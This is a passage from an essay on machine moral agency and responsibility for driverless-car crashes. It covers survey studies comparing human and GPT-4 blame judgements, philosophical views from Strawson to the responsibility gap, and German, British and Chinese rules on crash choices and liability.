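| Semi-automated car | 325 people | 7.42 | 7.92 |
| Semi-automated car | GPT-4 | 8.30 | 9.01 |
| Supermarket vehicle | 259 people | 5.24 | 6.73 |
| Supermarket vehicle | GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 |
| Supermarket vehicle | GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 |

GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference for the semi-automated car. In every other comparison, the machine got more blame.

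However, in the story about the machine, participants judged how much to blame "the automated driving system and its manufacturer". Some of the extra blame may therefore have been for the manufacturer, since people ordinarily blame companies and the story about the human driver had no equivalent.

Another of their studies avoids this problem by using four accidents caused by bad luck, such as a falling tree, and asking only about the driver or the car. GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and less right than the human's. But both models tended to rate the car as less responsible, often with the explanation that it had no intentions and that its developers should share the responsibility. In earlier research, Americans who judged the same accidents held the car more responsible than the human driver. So the manufacturer probably does not fully explain people's reactions,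 though some people may have meant only that the car caused the harm.

Chu and colleagues call the pattern a bias but acknowledge it could be justified. It may be reasonable to expect more from a new technology than from a tired human, and harsh judgements may push companies to improve their cars.

Anger doesn't fully explain why people blamed the machine more, either. They felt worse about the semi-automated car's crash when the machine had caused it, but in the supermarket story they felt equally bad about both versions and still blamed the machine more. GPT-4 rated its negative feelings about the supermarket vehicle at 8.50 out of 10 when a machine was driving. Chu and colleagues doubt that it felt anything. If they are right, a system can produce humanlike blame ratings without feeling resentment.

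### Ratings of moral advice

People can also judge a machine's moral reasoning without knowing that it comes from a machine. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked philosophy undergraduates and GPT-4 to explain why ten actions were or were not wrong. The actions ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers picked the best student answers from a class of 68 but used GPT-4's first answer each time. They then showed the ten pairs to 286 US adults, only seven of whom guessed that a machine had written any of the answers.

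Participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational and trustworthy than the student's, and rated GPT-4 as the more virtuous author, but its lead was modest. On intelligence, the median participant preferred GPT-4 in three more pairs than they preferred the student. On virtue, the difference was only one pair. There was no clear difference in compassion. After the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of participants identified the computer's answer more than half the time.

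Comparing a language model with a philosopher is a harder test than comparing it with undergraduates. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that people also rated a language model's advice slightly above that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot study in which people judged which advice was more useful, using twenty dilemmas from the column. The researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that differences in style would not decide the result.

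Readers saw only the finished advice, so their ratings are evidence of moral performance, not moral competence. We can also learn very little about an author's virtue from a good paragraph about robbery. Participants inferred virtue from it anyway, which is a reason not to rely on such inferences.

People seem to judge moral answers partly by who they think wrote them. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 153 people answers that humans and older GPT-3.5 models had given to various dilemmas. In the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as pushing a man off a footbridge, participants agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones. But overall, they agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias, but participants guessed the source themselves, so some may have disliked an answer first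 and then decided that a machine wrote it.

### Responsibility without free will

The sceptic says a moral agent must have free will. Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, asked 25 participants in Spain about John, who is sitting in his autonomous vehicle. Participants judged whether John acted freely when he was touching the steering wheel, and whether the vehicle acted freely when he wasn't. They attributed free will more consistently to John than to the vehicle. Astobiza concludes that the public does not attribute free will to machines, but the sample is too small to establish this.

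If Astobiza is nevertheless right, people may not accept the sceptic's requirements for responsibility. Aharoni and colleagues' participants thought it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever become conscious, with an average of 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, but gave an average of 3.5 when asked how far AI systems should be held responsible for the information they share. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* found people in the United States, Japan and Germany "rather willing" to attribute moral responsibility to AI systems, even though the researchers had tried to separate such responsibility from merely causing harm.

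People may have a less demanding idea of responsibility than the sceptic does, or they may not have thought about whether their answers are consistent. They may also be speaking loosely, as we do when we say that a car doesn't want to start. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) point out in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* that people often explain robots' behaviour by beliefs and desires, but that it is unclear whether they think the robots really have them.

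### Whether everyone could be wrong

On one view, these studies have no bearing on whether machines are moral agents, because moral agency requires certain capacities and people can be mistaken about what has them.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" that holding people responsible consists largely in being ready to feel attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and indignation towards them. He thought that these attitudes respond to the good or ill will people show, and express a demand that they treat each other with some regard. If a stranger treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you would resent only the contempt. We drop the resentment if we learn that somebody pushed him. We also suspend it, at least partly, towards small children and people with severe mental disorders, whom we try to teach,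 treat or manage instead. Strawson thought that a theoretical belief in determinism would not give us good reason to abandon these attitudes.

A car would not become a moral agent just because enough people resented it. People swear at printers, and a printer would not become a moral agent even if everybody did so. Conversely, if a society refused to treat a minority as people who could answer for what they did, the members of that minority would still be moral agents.

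Strawson is better read as saying that the practice of blame has its own standards. To resent someone is to make a demand of them, so resentment is out of place towards something that cannot understand or respond to a demand. People can therefore be wrong about whether a machine is responsible, even if responsibility depends on our practices. This reading lets us leave open whether determinism is true, but it brings back the question of whether machines have moral understanding. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* challenges the common assumption that robots cannot be responsible in the way mature humans are.

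On this view, blame ratings for an imaginary crash are weak evidence, especially since GPT-4 produces similar ratings. Studying people who have worked with a machine for months would be more informative. Researchers could examine whether these people still resent the machine after an engineer has explained the fault, whether they demand an explanation from the machine or from its maker, and whether an apology from the machine would make any difference to them.

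### Deciding how to include machines

Behdadi and Munthe propose that philosophers ask how far we ought to include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible, instead of asking what moral agency requires and whether machines have it. The answer would depend on the value of the machine's work, the harm it might do and the effects on human relationships, and nobody would need the term "moral agent".

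Part of their case is that we never observe other people's minds directly. We treat people as moral agents because of what they say and do, so if a machine did the same, we would have reason to treat it as if it were one too. Behdadi and Munthe add that when in doubt we should treat a machine as a moral agent, because wrongly excluding a real one would be worse than wrongly including something else. Véliz doubts that an algorithm will ever fully match the behaviour of a human moral agent, in which case the argument would not apply.

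Counting machines as moral agents too readily also has a drawback. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more for wrongdoing and blamed the company behind it less. This supports Véliz's worry that the makers of algorithms will escape blame. *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) discusses one response, which is to count some AI systems as moral agents because this benefits the people they affect, while still blaming and sanctioning the humans whose actions led to the outcome.

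A critic can object that Behdadi and Munthe's proposal settles the original question by convention. A country could decide to put robots on trial, but that would not make the robots able to act for moral reasons. Behdadi and Munthe can reply that they mean to replace the original question rather than answer it, and that this is enough for some purposes. For example, a hospital can require an AI system to record the reasons for its recommendations without knowing whether the system is a moral agent.

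The question of whether machines can be moral agents is harder to avoid when it comes to blame, because whether we should blame something depends partly on what it can do. Behdadi and Munthe accept that any criterion that excludes machines may also exclude some humans who should count as moral agents, and that any criterion broad enough to include all those humans may also include machines that should not count. To choose a criterion, we would have to decide which capacities matter, which is what the old debate was about. Stenseke's thesis proposes a theory that combines the capacity-based and practice-based approaches.

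Behdadi and Munthe suggest that we might treat very advanced machines like children, whom we hold responsible for more as they grow up. We often do this slightly before a child is ready, because being held responsible helps her learn. That would be a good reason to reproach a robot that remembered the reproach and changed its behaviour, but a much weaker one for a language model, which usually keeps nothing from one conversation to the next.

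## Laws and official codes on crash choices and responsibility

After the crash in Santa Monica, someone at Waymo had to explain the car's speed. Some governments now decide in advance who is responsible for a driverless car. Germany also restricts how the car may choose when it cannot avoid harming someone.

### The German ethics rules

In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules for the transport ministry. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, car-industry executives and a Catholic bishop. They thought engineers should above all design cars to avoid dilemmas, for example by driving defensively. Rules 7, 8 and 9 concern the dilemmas that remain.

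Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. A car must hit a parked van or a dog if this prevents injury to a person. The commission admitted that the rule could go wrong, because a collision with a road tanker might cause an oil spill. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it had the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases.

Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, so a German car may not be programmed to favor the young, a common preference in surveys. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims, meaning sacrificing one person to save several. But under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, which seems to contradict the ban on offsetting.

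In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in a case about shooting down hijacked planes that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. To reconcile its guidance with this ruling, the Ethics Commission distinguished a policy from a choice between known people. The people on a hijacked plane are already identifiable, but a programmer writing a car's software doesn't know who the victims will be. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed.

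Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of five, and you are equally likely to be any of the six. Your chance of being hit is 50% if the car chooses between them at random, and about 17% if it always hits the one person. You would have reason to accept the
second policy in advance, even though you might be that person.

The commission required such programming to reduce the risk to every road user equally, which is harder to achieve. A night-shift worker who nearly always walks alone might have a 90% chance of being the single person in such a crash, so the policy would raise her risk from 50% to 90%. The commission also failed to agree about cases where several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save, which is roughly the situation of Foot's tram driver.

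### What Rule 8 assumes about moral agency

Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. The Ethics Commission held that no one can standardise these decisions or program an answer that is ethically beyond question, because they depend too much on the actual situation. A technical system therefore cannot "replace or anticipate the decision of a responsible driver" who has the moral capacity to judge correctly.

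The commission's example is a car on a hillside road that comes upon several children playing. A human driver would decide for himself whether to risk his own death by going over the cliff or risk killing the children. In a highly automated car, a programmer or a learning machine would have made that decision for him. The commission worried that people would then no longer govern themselves in matters of life and death, even if the programmed decision was right.

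This worry seems overstated. A passenger in an ordinary taxi also leaves such decisions to the driver, and we don't usually think she has lost her autonomy.

Rule 8 also relies on the idea that general rules cannot capture good moral judgement. This objection is weaker against systems that learn from examples. A human driver with half a second to react may not exercise much judgement either.

The commission's point about excuses is stronger. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A court can consider what she saw, how much time she had and how frightened she was. A programmer who chose the same outcome long before the crash cannot claim to have panicked. The court's decision to excuse the driver also cannot be turned into a rule for the car, because the court did not find that killing the one person was right.

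Only someone we could otherwise blame needs an excuse. Rule 8 therefore treats the driver, but not the car, as a moral agent. It was reasonable to assume that the cars of 2017 were not moral agents, but the commission did not argue that no machine could ever be one.

TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with the business ethicist and commission member Christoph Lütge, carries the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". Programmers can avoid choosing victims by age, but they will still influence who gets hurt, because the weights they assign to different risks will favour one path over another.

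### Germany's 2021 law

In 2021, Germany turned part of this into binding law. The law covers Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without a human driver in areas that the authorities have approved. Each must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

- It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
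- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weigh them by personal features.

The federal government cited the commission's Rule 7 in its explanation of the bill and agreed that no law could settle every individual dilemma in advance (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021). The three requirements leave out the ban on offsetting victims and do not mention how many people are at risk. A manufacturer that programmed its cars to hit fewer people would not obviously violate them, although the constitution also limits what the state can permit.

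The law deals with moral judgement more directly in everyday situations. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way round it crosses a solid line. A human driver would check for oncoming traffic and go round. A self-driving car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must put itself in a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send data to a "technical supervisor", who decides whether to allow the manoeuvre. The supervisor must be a human being, not a company, but does not have to watch the car constantly and may be in charge of several.

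The car must also refuse a manoeuvre that the supervisor orders if it would endanger people. The requirement shows that the German government trusted the car to detect some dangers better than a distant human. It does not imply that the car understands why those dangers matter or disobeys out of conscience, since a lift door that reopens when it touches somebody's foot also overrides the person pressing the button.

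According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, these crash requirements were still in force in May 2026. Few Level 3 or Level 4 cars were in use. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had announced they would drop their Level 3 systems, which still need a driver who can take over, and some German manufacturers planned to introduce robotaxis later that year.

The commission wrote in Rule 10 that accountability would shift from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and public authorities. German law also keeps an older form of liability. If a software failure causes a driverless shuttle to injure a cyclist, the shuttle's keeper, probably a transport company, is liable even if it maintained the shuttle perfectly. The cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The keeper escapes liability only for force majeure, which does not normally include technical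 faults. The supervisor is liable if she negligently or deliberately failed in her duties, and the manufacturer may be liable for a defective product.

### Britain and China

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains no comparable list of priorities for crashes. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. A licensed operator would be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys where nobody in the car is in charge. The law firm Ashfords explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that drivers will not be held responsible while the car is in self-driving mode.

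This part of the Act was not yet in force in June 2026. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) set out ten draft principles that month, and the consultation closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

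None of the ten drafts specifies whom a car should hit. The sixth comes closest, under which cars should minimise risk to their occupants and other road users without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. Suppose driverless cars reduced deaths among car occupants in a region from 80 a year to 30, but raised deaths among cyclists from 10 to 15. Total deaths would fall by 45, but the cars would still do badly by this principle. The German commission expressed a similar concern when it demanded that programming reduce everyone's risk equally.

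Under another draft principle, cars should predict hazards and respond to them proactively. This is closer to Koopman's view of the Santa Monica crash than to Waymo's, because a regulator could ask whether a careful driver would have slowed down before the girl appeared. The Department for Transport rejected a numerical safety target, partly because there would be too little British data to show whether cars had met it. It also left out a principle on explainability, which it thought other parts of the regulations should cover.

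The Act refers to a vehicle that "has committed a traffic infraction", as though the car were the offender, but the car is not put on trial. The infraction is a ground for changing, suspending or withdrawing the vehicle's authorisation, so the company can lose permission to operate it.

China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for driving automation on July 23, 2025. They cover systems from emergency assistance at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*. Li (2025) reports in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* that systems must put human life first, inside and outside the vehicle, and seek to minimise harm when an accident is unavoidable. This is close to Germany's Rule 7, but "minimise harm" does not specify how to compare harms to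 different people.

The Chinese guidelines also require clear liability. According to *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang and Liu, 2025), the guidelines apply to entities involved in the technology, such as its developers. German and British law likewise place duties on people and companies, and neither treats the vehicle as responsible.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose a man in an inflatable dinosaur costume steps into the road, and a driverless car hits him because its network has classified him as a balloon. The engineers tested the car thoroughly but did not anticipate this situation. The passenger was asleep in the back, as the law allowed. It is hard to say who deserves blame.

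The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. The argument is roughly:

1. We can fairly blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it.
2. The people who build and use a learning machine sometimes lack that control, because the machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned and they cannot fully predict it.
3. The machine is not a moral agent, so we cannot blame it either.
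4. Therefore, there are harms for which we cannot fairly blame anyone.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon chose to attack soldiers who had surrendered, its programmers might have been unable to predict the attack and its commander unable to prevent it. Punishing the weapon would make no sense, since it could not suffer.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, add that we can hold something responsible only if we could imagine feeling remorse for having blamed it unjustly. A judge who learns she has imprisoned an innocent woman may be haunted by it for years. It is hard to imagine her feeling such remorse over a car she had wrongly blamed. The example fits how we see cars now, but perhaps we would feel differently about a machine we had worked with for twenty years. Sparrow and Flenady accept that their account is controversial.

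Véliz and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson reply that there is always a human to hold responsible. In passages that Sparrow and Flenady quote, Véliz calls algorithms "nothing but tools" and says their makers and users are fully responsible for them. Bryson says that damage done by a tool is usually the operator's fault, or perhaps the manufacturer's if the tool was badly made.

This reply fits many real crashes, including the one in Tempe. People can be responsible for taking an unreasonable risk even if they didn't predict exactly when a failure would happen.

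It works less well for the man in the costume, if the company took every reasonable precaution. The company chose to sell its cars knowing they would occasionally kill people in ways it had not foreseen, but so do companies that make ordinary cars. If driverless cars prevent many more deaths than they cause, releasing them may have been the right decision, and it would be strange to blame the company for it.

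Another reply is that the gap is real but familiar, since there may also be nobody to blame when a driver has an unexpected seizure. The Ethics Commission accepted something similar for machines. It held that it is always wrong for an autonomous vehicle to kill someone, but that the manufacturer, like the maker of an airbag that inflates improperly, is not liable if it did everything that people could reasonably expect of it. The commission also required manufacturers to keep monitoring and improving the cars they had already delivered, so a company that learned about the costume and did nothing would be to blame for the next such death.

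The responsibility gap would also close if the machine were a moral agent, because we could then blame the machine, so the argument for the gap needs its third premise. That argument assumes that machines are not moral agents, so nobody can use the gap as evidence that they are not.

### Legal liability and moral responsibility

A parliament can close part of the gap by statute. Sparrow and Flenady note that people harmed by machines may want compensation, while people wronged by them may want to know who is to blame. The law can guarantee compensation by specifying who has to pay, but it can't make that person blameworthy.

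Suppose a woman in Germany swerves to avoid five children and kills a man on the pavement. She acted unlawfully but may not be culpable, and the insurer of the car's keeper has to compensate the man's family. The insurer would also have to pay if a driverless car swerved the same way, because the family's claim against the keeper does not depend on whether the driver had moral understanding, or even on whether there was a driver.

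Legislators could also make the car itself liable by registering it as a legal person with its own insurance fund. The family could then sue the car, but its legal status would not give it any more understanding of the man's death. The present law also does not show that a machine could never be a moral agent. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees do at work, even though the employees are moral agents.
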